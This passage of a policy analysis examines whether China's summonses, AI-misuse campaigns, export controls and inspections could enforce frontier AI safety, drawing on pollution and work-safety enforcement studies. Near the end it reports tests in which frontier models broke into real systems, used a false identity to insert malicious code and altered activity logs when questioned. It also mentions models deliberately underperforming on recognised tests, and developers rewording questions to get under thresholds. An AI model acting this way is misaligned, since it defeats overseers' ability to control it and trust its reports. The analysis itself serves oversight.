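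A past fine can strengthen a later regulatory talk, which is why officials mentioned Alibaba's fine to the 34 platforms. Officials have no comparable fine to cite to a frontier AI developer, because skipping a test for biological risks breaks no law.

### Which frontier obligations would be quick

A regulator could probably get written safety policies from the leading developers within days. The 34 pledges are a close parallel, and a developer could publish a safety policy with little effort. A first round of capability tests, like the one in the hypothetical 30-day summons, should also be quick.

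Thresholds would be quick to write but easy to weaken. A developer that promised not to release a model with "unacceptable" risks could decide for itself which risks were acceptable, just as Meituan could decide what counted as "unreasonable means". Regulators would do better to specify the test and the score that triggers action.

Some safeguards would be as quick to carry out and as easy to check as the order to close the joke app. If officials found that a public chatbot answered certain questions about pathogens, the developer could block those answers within hours and the officials could ask again to check. Keeping the chatbot safe against requests nobody had yet thought of would be harder, and ByteDance's repeated trouble with content suggests that regulators would have to keep coming back. Safeguards that slow the model down or turn away paying customers would probably meet the same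 resistance as the order on ticket packages.

Incident reporting has no close match among these cases, because regulators usually began with a problem they already knew about. The closest is the self-inspections of April 2021, when regulators asked each company to look for its own violations and offered a month without penalties as an incentive. Ctrip's exclusive deals survived that month, and an AI developer could similarly keep quiet about a worrying incident.

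Withholding a model is the most expensive obligation, and the one for which Ant and Didi are the most useful precedents. Officials could hold up a public chatbot's filing while the developer fixed the problem, much as the Shanghai exchange held up Ant's listing. A developer that releases its weights on an overseas website is more like Didi when it listed in New York. If officials only hinted that the developer should wait, it might release the weights anyway. The CAC could still investigate and fine the developer afterwards, as it did with Didi, but it could not recall the weights.

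## What regulators have used these tools for in AI

Since 2025, Chinese officials have summoned AI developers, run two national campaigns against the misuse of AI and discussed export limits with several leading Chinese AI companies. Most of their demands have concerned harmful content, missing labels, unregistered services and child protection. The table groups the main actions by aim.

| Aim | Actions | What officials wanted |
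|---|---|---|
| Content | 2025 Qinglang campaign; phase two of the 2026 campaign | Less fraud, rumour, pornography and impersonation made with AI |
| Labelling and filing | Wuxi summons (March 2026); ByteDance labelling case (April 2026); phase one of the 2026 campaign | Labels on AI-generated material; registration of AI services |
| Child protection | Phase two of the 2026 campaign; Shanghai summonses (August 2026) | Better filters for material that harms minors |
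| Cybersecurity | OpenClaw warnings (spring 2026); parts of phase one of the 2026 campaign | Safer use of AI agents; protection against tampered training data |
| Keeping technology in China | Commerce ministry meetings (June and July 2026); export proposals (October 2026) | Limits on foreign access to the best models; registration before export |
| Several of these at once | World Internet Conference visits (reported June 2026); MIIT benchmark (July 2026) | Information about companies' safety practices; a common set of tests |
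| Catastrophic risk | No publicly known summons, campaign or forum | Nothing |

Officials have come closest to addressing catastrophic risk in two cases. The CAC praised a developer for stopping people from writing malware with its AI, and the commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI that generates malicious code.

### The 2025 campaign

On 30 April 2025 the CAC announced a three-month Qinglang campaign against the misuse of AI. Much of it continued earlier campaigns against rumours, fraud and pornography. But Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, noticed that this time the CAC was also going after developers. He listed six targets:

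1. Unregistered AI products, including those that remove people's clothes in photos or clone their faces and voices without permission.
2. Tools and lessons for making deepfakes.
3. Training data that contains false information or comes from illegal sources.
4. Weak systems for reviewing content.
5. Missing labels on AI-generated material.
6. Poor safety controls in sensitive fields such as healthcare and finance, where a model's false statements could mislead people.

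Officials chose the sixth target because a model's wrong answers could do harm. This concern with harm makes it look the most promising target for frontier safety, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous because its answers are right. A developer could therefore cut the model's error rate, satisfy the CAC and make this danger worse.

The campaign also shows that officials don't always wait for detailed rules. They demanded labels in April, four months before the new labelling measures took effect. Colville could not tell whether these problems had become more common or the CAC was acting as a precaution. Precaution would be mildly encouraging, since frontier safety depends on officials acting before anyone has been hurt.

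### The 2026 campaign

The CAC launched a larger, two-phase campaign in April 2026. The first phase dealt mainly with how companies build and supervise AI services, and the second with what people make with them. The figures below come from a CAC notice on 新华网 and from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

| | Phase one, reported 6 July | Phase two, reported 2 September |
|---|---|---|
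| Main targets | Unregistered models, weak safety filters, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors |
| Items removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Products dealt with | More than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products | More than 2,400 websites and apps |
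| Other removals | More than 1,300 AI goods on sale; nine open-source datasets | None reported |

The second column may not cover phase two alone. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), a report on a Guangzhou newspaper group's app, treats the figures as totals for the whole campaign, which is hard to reconcile with the 6 million items removed in phase one.

Phase one came closer to the work of a frontier regulator. Data poisoning, for example, means planting false or malicious material where an AI system will learn from it. An attacker could use it to give a model a hidden flaw that ordinary tests would miss. The nine datasets are few compared with six million posts, but removing them shows that officials can remove material that developers use to train models. They could also remove a dataset that taught models dangerous virology.

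In Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek, local officials also looked at how well models screened content and whether their training text was safe. They had companies run frequent regression tests, which repeat old tests after each change to a system to check that past faults have not returned. Frontier developers need the same routine, because a safeguard that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. Guangdong's office combined technical checks and on-site supervision with summonses.

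The CAC's notice credits four leading developers with specific improvements.

| Developer | Measure | Use for frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Better matching of digital fingerprints and blocking of keywords | Small: it mainly catches known material and forbidden words |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | A review model for text and other media, with extra checks on conversations where the user's intent reverses | Moderate: people can use the same trick to obtain dangerous instructions |
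| MiniMax (稀宇) | Spotting and blocking people who use AI to write viruses and phishing software | Direct, but only for cyber misuse |
| DeepSeek | Checks for abnormal data during collection and preparation, to stop malicious samples from secretly manipulating a model | Moderate: it could make hidden flaws less likely |

MiniMax's measure is the closest either campaign came to a frontier safeguard, because it deals with a dangerous use of the model, whereas most of the campaign dealt with offensive or misleading output. But people wrote viruses and phishing software long before AI could help them. The larger worry about frontier models is that they could find unknown flaws in important systems and carry out an attack with little human help. A developer can block requests for phishing software without testing whether its model has these abilities.

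MiniMax also releases open-source models, and it cannot monitor what people do with downloaded copies.

The notice leaves open whether the CAC demanded any of these measures. The companies may have had them already and mentioned them when officials asked for good examples. It also gives no figures for how often MiniMax's blocking works.

### Phase two and the chatbots

In phase two, officials turned to the material itself. 羊城派 lists seven kinds of problem, including AI remakes of characters from classics such as *Journey to the West*, invented disaster rescues, the use of "one-click undressing" tools to sexualize images of minors, and digital humans that impersonate real people to sell goods in livestreams.

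The CAC told ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which run four of China's best-known chatbots (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot), to inspect themselves and get better at recognising and blocking material that harms minors. These companies and other platforms improved their detection models, added real-time warnings and updated their banks of risky questions. Guangdong's cyberspace office summoned major platforms as a group, and Shanghai's had local platforms run compliance tests.

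The question banks are the easiest of these measures to reuse. A developer that already tests its chatbot with questions about sexual content could add questions about toxins or cyberattacks in an afternoon, and officials could check the answers using the same list. This would test whether the chatbot refuses, but not what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

The campaign also worked through app stores. Huawei's store began checking AI apps for filing and labels during phase one. By September, the stores run by Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had also tightened their vetting, according to Xinhua. App stores give the CAC strong leverage over consumer products, because most people get their apps there, but none over model weights, which developers usually publish on other websites.

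### Children and AI companions

In August 2026, Shanghai's internet regulator inspected local video, gaming, social media, shopping and AI platforms to protect children, and summoned the six with the more serious problems, according to MLex's *Shanghai summons six platforms in national online child-protection crackdown* (2026). The six may not have included any AI platforms.

The biggest change to AI products that year came from a formal rule rather than an informal tool. Ahead of the rules on AI companions, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent told their chatbots' users that they would remove custom AI personas, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by ChinaTechNews. Users had created virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols.

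The campaign against AI misuse was running at the same time and may have added to the pressure. But the companies acted on the rule's timetable and removed exactly the feature the rule covered. The campaign notices describe companies that "strengthened" or "improved" their systems, which is much harder to check than whether a feature was removed.

ByteDance kept part of the business. Its notice sent users to a separate companion app, much as the company had once rebuilt its banned joke app under another name. Still, ByteDance lost more than any developer did from the results the CAC credited to either campaign.

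### OpenClaw

OpenClaw posed a different problem because no Chinese company controlled it. This open-source AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026. In February MIIT warned that badly configured copies could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. In March Bloomberg reported that the authorities had told government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

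These were sensible precautions against an agent with access to private files. Officials had nobody to summon, because an Austrian programmer had created OpenClaw and anyone could download the code, so they restricted the users they could most easily command. Private users could go on running it.

Officials would be in a similar position if a dangerous open-weight model were released. They could order banks and ministries not to use it, but the people most likely to misuse it would ignore such an order.

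### The MIIT benchmark and the World Internet Conference visits

MIIT's benchmark project might eventually give regulators a common set of tests. A research centre under the ministry announced it on 13 July 2026 and invited companies and experts to help build it, with applications due the next day. The centre said existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs. Chen reports that the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated tools will bombard models with unusual inputs under human supervision. One aim is to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

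The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing standard, so MIIT is probably building a better way to run the existing checks. That would still be useful, because resistance to jailbreaks matters as much for questions about pathogens as for questions about politics. But if the 31 risks are the same, the benchmark will miss dangerous capabilities, as the filing standard does.

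The World Internet Conference, a state-founded international body, has taken a softer approach. Its AI committee visited member companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and the cybersecurity firms 360, QiAnXin and DBAPPSecurity. *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, reports that the committee found that the companies had safety measures in place from training to release, including internal evaluations, red teaming and content filtering. The committee plans to use what it learned to draft international guidance on managing AI risk.

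The article calls the visits an "inspection" and is hostile to Chinese regulation, so it may overstate how much pressure the companies were under. The committee was visiting its own members, so the visits were probably meant to exchange good practice rather than to find violations. Either way, they are weak evidence about safety, because a company can truthfully say it does red teaming when it only tests whether a chatbot will insult someone. The article does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities.

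### Keeping the best models in China

In June and July 2026, the commerce ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some the companies had not yet released. NDRC officials also attended. This account comes from the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on three people familiar with the talks.

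Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, and of restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. The meetings fitted a wider effort to keep Chinese AI in China. In April the NDRC had ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders.

Safety played some part in this. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Claude Mythos, because it could exploit software flaws and Washington might use it against China. But keeping Chinese models at home does little to reduce the danger from a foreign model, and it doesn't help officials find out whether a Chinese model could cause similar harm.

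On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The table combines the ministry's explanation on 凤凰网 with an Associated Press report on PBS News, *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

| Proposed treatment | AI technology or activity |
|---|---|
| Export banned | AI that generates and alters malicious code; core technology of models trained on sensitive national data; agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure |
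| Export restricted | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities; AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
| Automatic licence or similar easing | Open-source releases; computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad |
| Not controlled | Foreign use through apps, websites or APIs (connections that let other software use a model); technology already in the public domain |

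The ban on malicious-code technology is the strongest sign of concern about dangerous capabilities in any of these actions. The ministry warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use such technology against critical infrastructure, and said AI must always remain under human control. The ban's effect on frontier models would depend on how officials read it. They could apply it only to tools built to write malware, or to any general model that can write malware well, in which case a developer would need to test for that ability before releasing the weights abroad.

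The rest of the proposal suits protecting valuable technology better than preventing a catastrophe. A 2-trillion-parameter limit would cover Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, but size is a rough guide to danger, and "world-leading" measures how far ahead a model is. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API, because its weights would stay in China. That makes sense if officials are worried about losing the technology, but if they were worried about cyberattacks, they would also need to consider attackers with API accounts.

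Open-source releases would get the easiest treatment of all the restricted exports, even though an open-weight release is the only one nobody can reverse. The ministry says companies could usually go ahead once they had filed the paperwork.

Some legal experts had suggested a stricter approach in May. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. The most sensitive frontier models would either not be released publicly or be available only in China. The October proposal still uses tiers but drops the strictest one for open models.

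The companies may have influenced that. The ministry says it consulted the main firms before publishing its proposal, probably in part through the summer meetings. Officials may equally have decided on their own that open models help China win users abroad. In either case, the meetings did not work like a summons. Officials had no violation to correct, and the reports do not describe any company changing a release afterwards.

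The export list could become a safety tool, and there is a US precedent. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. It lifted the restriction on Fable after new safeguards were in place, according to The Straits Times. Chinese officials could likewise make an export licence conditional on a biological or cyber test, but not if the licence is granted automatically.

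### Registration before release

One part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register certain transfers of the listed technologies before exporting them. Companies must judge for themselves whether a transfer is covered.

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week for open-source release and licensing abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account cited by the Chinese business news site 第一财经 in *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). MiniMax then told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered some recent models and others it expected to release, 第一财经 reports in *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

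This change is small but important because at least one developer has now told the government about some of its models before releasing them. The filing system could miss a company that only published weights for others to download.

However, the form is easy to fill in, and the two companies had a strong reason to do it quickly if they wanted to keep selling abroad. The duty also rests on the Foreign Trade Law, so their response is evidence about a legal requirement with a set date, like the companion rules. Neither the ministry's explanation nor MiniMax's notice mentions a safety test, so a developer could register a model without anyone having measured its ability to help with a cyberattack.

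### No known summons over dangerous capabilities

No publicly reported summons up to early December 2026 concerned dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The announced targets of the two AI campaigns did not include biological or chemical weapons, models that deceive their evaluators, or models that escape their developers' control.

Officials know about these risks. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, set out five kinds of AI risk at a press conference. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) covers loss of control, among other subjects. The next day the CAC published its phase two results, which dealt with fake disasters, explicit images and impersonators.

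Officials may have asked developers about dangerous capabilities in private, even though no summons on the subject is publicly known. The public knows about the commerce ministry's meetings only because three people spoke to Reuters without permission. A regulator would have good reasons not to announce that a Chinese model could help with an attack, and developers might also prefer to keep such a conversation quiet.

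Even so, the public record suggests that officials have mostly used informal tools to enforce existing written duties. ByteDance had broken labelling rules, the Wuxi company had not registered its service, and platforms were already responsible for illegal content. Without a similar duty to test for biological risks, a local CAC office would be taking an unusual step on its own initiative if it summoned a developer over a missing test.

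The 2025 campaign is a partial exception, because officials asked for better controls on false medical and financial answers without waiting for a detailed rule. They could do the same for dangerous capabilities. The optimistic case depends on officials using informal pressure to go beyond the written rules, which they have rarely done in AI.

Developers seem to have adopted the same priorities. In December, the business news site 每经网 reported that police had inspected registered AI services and found that most operators still focused on making their models "say fewer wrong things".

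Regulators also did not use any of the campaigns or summonses to ask developers to report a model that had behaved dangerously inside the company. In September 2026 China and the United States set up a channel for telling each other about incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Chinese government could use it to warn the United States about a Chinese model only if the developer had told the government first.

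### Which developers the tools have reached

China Economic Review identifies the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's review of safety disclosures. They are a reasonable list of China's leading developers, and officials or reports of their meetings have named seven of them.

| Developer | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Both phases of the 2026 campaign; commerce ministry meetings; World Internet Conference visits |
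| ByteDance | Labelling case; phase two; commerce ministry meetings |
| Tencent | Phase two |
| Baidu | Phase two; World Internet Conference visits |
| DeepSeek | Phase one; export registration |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Phase one; commerce ministry meetings |
| MiniMax | Phase one; export registration |
| Moonshot | Not named, but its Kimi K3 exceeds the proposed export limit |
| StepFun | Not named |

The optimists are therefore right that regulators can reach frontier developers. In just over six months, officials dealt with most of the industry's leaders and the companies generally cooperated, so access to their executives does not seem to be the obstacle.

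Officials' requests have been much narrower than frontier safety. On safeguards, they have pushed companies to filter content and praised one for blocking malware. On testing, they have asked for checks of what chatbots say, and MIIT is developing more of these checks. The only visible threshold applies to exports and is based on size or technical leadership rather than danger. Officials have not publicly asked any developer to report a dangerous incident or to hold back a model because of what it could do.

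Officials could build on registration, since it now lets the government learn that an open-weight model is coming. They would still have to ask for test results along with the form, and give themselves time to read the results before the developer published the weights.

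## Whether compliance lasts and reaches what regulators cannot see

A developer could submit good test results in the month after a summons and stop testing once officials stopped paying attention. No published study appears to measure how long AI companies keep their promises to regulators. There is better evidence on air pollution, because China's environment ministry has summoned dozens of city leaders since 2014 and monitoring stations record pollution levels every day.

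### Air quality after a summons

Jin, Sumaila and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Policy Effect of China's Environmental Interview System*, examined 48 summonses of city governments between 2014 and 2020. They used regression discontinuity, which tests for a sudden jump around a particular date, and adjusted for weather, winter heating and working days. The table gives their main estimates in micrograms per cubic metre.

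| Pollutant | Change, four weeks either side | Change, 26 weeks either side |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | −42.5 | +8.5 (not significant) |
| Larger particles (PM10) | −52.1 | +7.6 (not significant) |
| Nitrogen dioxide | −8.3 | +2.0 (not significant) |
| Sulphur dioxide | −7.4 (not significant) | −1.4 (not significant) |
| Ozone | −0.8 (not significant) | +2.6 (not significant) |

Similar neighbouring cities that the ministry had not summoned showed no significant change. To check for faked data, Jin and colleagues removed days on which a city's air quality index fell just inside the official "good" range, where officials have most reason to adjust a reading, and still found the improvement.

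The summons probably did clean the air, but by much less than the four-week figures suggest. Jin and colleagues measured the change from the day each city's air improved, up to ten days after the summons, which makes a sharp fall more likely to appear. In their other model, which covers 119 days, the immediate fall in fine particles was only 3.4 micrograms.

The improvement also faded. The estimates were about as large with eight weeks of data on either side of the summons, but with 26 weeks none was statistically significant. (Jin and colleagues describe the 26-week estimates as negative, although most in their table are positive.) The method can't show when the gains disappeared. But Tianjin, Handan, Baoding, Harbin and Linfen each appear twice in the sample because the ministry summoned them again, at least partly over air pollution.

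Jin and colleagues suggest that local governments concentrated on the two kinds of particles because their superiors assessed them on those pollutants. Ozone got less attention and is also harder to control. An AI developer might likewise improve its score on the one biological test officials had named without reducing its model's other dangerous abilities.

Linyi, a city in Shandong province, illustrates how local leaders get quick results. In February 2015 the ministry summoned its mayor after inspectors found major violations at 13 of its 15 largest companies. Denise van der Kamp describes what happened next in *Clean Air at What Cost?*. Five days after the summons, the city ordered 57 large factories to stop production, including some that inspectors had found to be obeying the law, and told another 412 to cut output. Fine-particle pollution fell by 25% between January and May, though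 some of that may be seasonal, since northern cities burn less coal for heating in spring. An official later estimated that the measures had eliminated 60,000 jobs and caused defaults on 100 billion yuan of loans. After several months, a looming debt crisis forced the city to lift the ban.

Van der Kamp argues that Beijing uses such crude measures because it cannot fully control local officials. It can easily confirm that a factory has closed, but checking whether a local inspector is enforcing emission limits correctly takes far more work. Regulators who could not judge a developer's safety tests might similarly be tempted to ban a whole class of models, because a ban would be easy to check. But developers would then have little reason to test carefully, since a safe model would be banned along with the dangerous ones.

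### When the gains last longer

Beijing also sends inspection teams to the provinces to look for pollution and for officials who tolerate it. *Has central environmental protection inspection improved air quality* compared changes in inspected places with changes elsewhere over the same period (a method called difference-in-differences). The inspections reduced sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and both kinds of particles measured. Ozone rose, and carbon monoxide did not change significantly.

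Researchers disagree about how long these gains last. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the first round of inspections had a lasting effect, but mainly on larger particles and sulphur dioxide. Van der Kamp, citing her own *Can police patrols prevent pollution?* (2021), writes that provincial officials go back to protecting offenders months after the inspectors leave, and that pollution returns to its earlier level.

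One way to make the gains last is to repeat inspections regularly. Before the central inspections began, economically important companies broke more environmental standards than others and received fewer penalties. *Regularized campaigns as a new institution for effective governance*, which draws on confidential government data about individual companies, finds that these gaps narrowed significantly once the inspections became regular, and stayed narrower between rounds. This is encouraging for AI because the most important AI companies are also the ones whose models most need testing.

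In *Recentralization and the long‐lasting effect of campaign‐style enforcement*, Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024) studied the environmental summonses of 2014 to 2016 and found that their effect could last beyond the short term when the central government had real as well as formal authority over the issue. For AI, that would mean a national body following up with a developer itself, rather than leaving this to a city that had invested in the company.

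Liu, Lo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a national energy-saving drive in *Campaign-style enforcement and regulatory compliance*. Campaigns improved compliance when local officials had incentives to cooperate and a clear line of command. But *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2015), a published commentary, objects that this evidence relies on self-interested reports by the people who carried out the policy. The air-quality studies at least had data from monitoring stations, and van der Kamp notes that regulators have also put automatic emission monitors in China's large factories. No comparable device exists for data centres that could record whether a model had learned to help make a pathogen.

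### Deaths just below the ceiling

Self-reported figures become even less reliable when careers depend on them. In 2004 China gave each province "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, and officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling risked losing promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that reported deaths changed abruptly at the ceiling for every category of accident. With honest reporting, provinces should have finished just above a ceiling about as often as just below it, so the abrupt change suggests that officials manipulated the figures.

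The programme may still have saved lives. Accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. But the figures came from the same reporting system, so it is hard to know how much of that fall was real.

A capability threshold would create the same temptation. If a score of 50 on a biological test blocked a release, a developer whose model scored 51 would have a strong reason to reword a few questions, rerun the test and report a 49. Fisman and Wang could detect the pattern because they had data on many provinces and several kinds of accident. China has so few frontier developers that a regulator might never collect enough scores to detect a similar pattern.

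An earlier study by the same economists, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015), is more worrying for accident prevention. It found that workers at politically connected Chinese companies died at two to three times the rate of those at unconnected ones. Connected companies had fewer reports of major safety violations in years without a death, but the same rate as unconnected companies in years with a fatal accident. The most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked hazards at connected companies until somebody died. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety regulators had to meet targets to win promotion, so the incentives helped even if they also encouraged officials to adjust the numbers.

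### Work-safety summonses

China's system for summoning officials over industrial accidents is better designed than the CAC's. The Work Safety Committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued trial rules for it in February 2018, the *安全生产约谈实施办法（试行）*. The main triggers depend on the accident's severity. A "major" accident generally means at least ten deaths, and a "relatively large" one at least three.

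| Main triggers | Whom officials summon |
|---|---|
| An "especially major" accident, or weak implementation of central safety decisions | The head of the provincial government |
| Two major accidents in 30 days, or three in six months | The provincial leader responsible for safety |
| One major accident, or three relatively large ones in six months | The head of the city government |
| Failure to fix a major hazard under the committee office's supervision | The head of the city government |

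The local government receives written notice and must prepare an account of what happened, why, and what it will do. The officials who call the meeting can also require company heads to attend. The meeting ends with agreed measures and a deadline for the local government to report back in writing. The officials then check the report and can inspect the site if they think it necessary. A local government that makes poor progress and has further accidents faces public criticism and referral to the disciplinary authorities.

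Under the committee office's 2021 rules on evaluating corrective measures, officials must also return between ten months and a year after an accident case closes to check what has been done about each of the investigators' recommendations. They may bring in outside experts. An AI regulator could copy most of this, but it would need a much shorter interval because a developer may replace its best model several times in ten months.

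Officials use these summonses regularly. In November 2026 the committee's office summoned the heads of 11 city governments in seven provinces (唐, 2026, *国务院安委会办公室对11个市级政府开展安全生产约谈*). Baotou, Nanyang and Xiangyang had suffered major accidents that year, and the other eight cities had each had at least three relatively large accidents within six months. Ten national bodies attended, including the ministries of emergency management and public security. They demanded checks on mines, fireworks, dangerous chemicals and fire risks in crowded places, and told the cities to hold companies' ultimate beneficiaries responsible as well as their managers.

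The office held another meeting in December with the heads of Quanzhou and Taiyuan after fires in both cities had killed many people, 新华网 reported. It told them to investigate serious hazards as though they had already caused accidents. That is good advice, but the office gave it to them only after the fires.

### If the first accident is the catastrophe

Acting after an accident still makes sense for fires and mines. China has many buildings and mines, so officials can learn from a fire in one city what to look for in hundreds of others. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, inspecting other models afterwards would be too late to stop it.

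Work-safety officials have tried to deal with this problem. Their 2018 rules let them summon a mayor over an unrepaired hazard even if nobody has been hurt. In 2022 Shaanxi province issued trial rules that let officials punish companies, regulators and local leaders whose neglect has created a hazard, before an accident happens. The transport ministry's 2025 rules on safety warnings and summonses provide for an industry-wide warning after a serious near-miss, and state that a summons does not replace a penalty.

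AI has near-misses too. *AI越界警示* (Hu Naying, 2026) describes recent tests in which frontier models went beyond their assigned tasks and broke into real systems. One model created a false identity to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project, then altered its activity records when people questioned it. Hu is a deputy head of the safety governance department at the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the government-affiliated body that has also tested code-generating models. Hu says these cases don't prove that AI is generally out of control, and some of the tests were run with the safeguards used in public products switched off.

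Regulators could treat such a case as the AI equivalent of a near-miss and summon the developer immediately. They could also summon a developer that had left a known fault unrepaired, as they can with a hazard in a mine. A fire inspector can find a locked exit by walking through the building, and knows from earlier fires why it matters, but a dangerous capability becomes visible only when somebody tests for it properly. A rule for summoning developers over hazards would therefore still depend on tests by the developer or an outsider.

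### What the police found inside AI companies

The public security ministry's inspections of registered AI services are the closest thing to a check on how AI companies behave after their paperwork is approved. In December findings reported by 每经网, the cybersecurity bureau said most operators were preoccupied with stopping models from saying wrong things and had no verifiable control over what the models produced or how data moved and was used.

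The bureau also said that filing is an admission procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. Some companies build a public service on another developer's registered model and assume that the developer's filing covers them. The bureau told these companies to complete their own registration and safety assessment.

Its most useful finding is that companies had bought security equipment and left it unused, or announced management rules and not followed them. The bureau called this the most common false appearance of compliance, but gave no figures on how often inspectors found it. These were ordinary security and data rules, and a company that ignores them could easily ignore a frontier safety policy, which is harder to follow and harder for an inspector to understand.

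The bureau responded by demanding proof that a company had carried out its own rules. If a company cannot show that it followed a rule, the police may treat the rule itself as evidence of poor management. This would give a developer a good reason to keep detailed records of its safety tests. But it would also give the developer a reason to promise less in writing, unless the law required it to have a safety policy.

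The bureau wants companies to fix basic security problems as part of their launch reviews and routine inspections, and to keep records of where their data came from and why they used it. Similar records of capability tests would help a great deal, but they would have to cover work done before launch, and these inspections concerned only services that companies had already registered.

### Telling a real test from a filed form

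Officials who order a platform to delete a post can search for it the next day, but a capability test happens inside the company. Its result also depends on how hard the testers tried.

Suppose a developer reports that its new open-weight model was given 200 tasks in laboratory biology and solved 60, a score of 30% against a limit of 50%. These figures are accurate, but according to the test logs, the model refused 120 of the tasks and solved 60 of the 80 it tried, or 75%. The refused tasks may have been harder, so 75% may be too high. Still, anyone who downloads the model can remove its tendency to refuse, so the regulator can learn little from the 30% score about what the model could do for someone who wants to misuse it.

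The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model completes a cyberattack task one time in ten, a developer that lets it try once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail. Over 20 independent attempts, the model has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker could keep trying for weeks, so a developer that stops after one attempt will make its model look much safer than it is.

An inspector could use the following questions to find out which kind of test the developer ran.

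| Question | What a weak form contains | What a serious test should leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did they test? | A product name | A digital fingerprint of the weights that matches the version for release |
| Were the safeguards on? | A statement that the model passed | Separate results with safeguards on and off, and a count of refusals |
| How hard did they try? | One score | The number of attempts, the tools allowed, and the time and computing power spent |
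| What did the model do? | A summary | Complete logs, including failed and abandoned runs |
| Can anyone repeat it? | A manager's signature | Access for outside testers to rerun part of the test |

The last row is the most important, because a company can fabricate the other records. The regulator could have independent engineers repeat just 20 of the 200 tasks, chosen at random, with the safeguards off. If the model's real success rate were 30%, it should solve about six. The chance of it solving 15 or more would be less than one in 10,000, so a result like that would show that the form had badly understated the danger. Twenty tasks would not be enough to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 35%, which is a problem if the limit lies between them. TC260's framework also warns that a model may recognise a test and deliberately perform worse, which could mislead the independent engineers as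 well as the developer.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to check, because officials have neither a filing nor a public chatbot to examine. They might not even know such a model exists. To find it, inspectors would need to look at records of large training runs, check which models employees have access to, and talk to staff without a manager present. Officials do none of this when they ask a platform to delete posts.

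### Independent tests and retests

Hu's October 2026 proposals would close part of this gap. Hu wants independent testing of highly autonomous models before release. Developers would have to re-evaluate a model after a major update or after giving it new tools or wider permissions. Each test would lead to feedback, corrections and a retest, so that safety requirements do not "stay on paper".

Each new version of a model would automatically trigger a retest, which addresses the fading that Jin and colleagues found in air pollution. Hu also explains that one test is not enough, because a model that behaved well in a chat window may behave differently once it can send emails or change files. Its harmful actions may also be hidden among thousands of normal ones, so a tester who reads only the final answer will miss them.

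Hu would extend risk management back into research and testing, and make clear who is responsible for high-risk training and experiments. That could cover models that developers use only internally. Hu would also have companies report safety incidents, protect their models' weights, and put controls outside the model, such as cutting off its network access, because telling a model to stay offline doesn't stop it from connecting.

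These ideas are realistic, since CAICT already does some of the work. It has repeated some of the tests in which models misbehaved, and found that under particular conditions certain frontier models went beyond their authorisation and attacked real systems. Hu admits that methods for testing models during development, measuring dangerous autonomy and monitoring models after release still need improvement. The proposals also concentrate on what AI agents do without permission. A model that answers a novice's questions about growing a pathogen would not be exceeding its permissions, so testers would need to check for that separately.

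The proposals appeared in an article in a state newspaper and are not binding. Hu does not say who would choose the independent testers, how long they would have with a model, or what would happen if it failed the retest. Those details would determine whether the testers found problems the developer had missed or hidden, or mainly added paperwork.

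## How much the public can see, and whether firms can object

Even if officials check a developer's tests carefully, outsiders learn about it only from what the officials or the developer publish. Chinese regulators publish some detail after a summons that ends in a penalty, mostly totals after a campaign, and usually nothing after a closed meeting.

### What regulators publish

The table compares one AI case of each kind from 2026. These cases are unusually well documented, so ordinary ones probably leave less of a public record.

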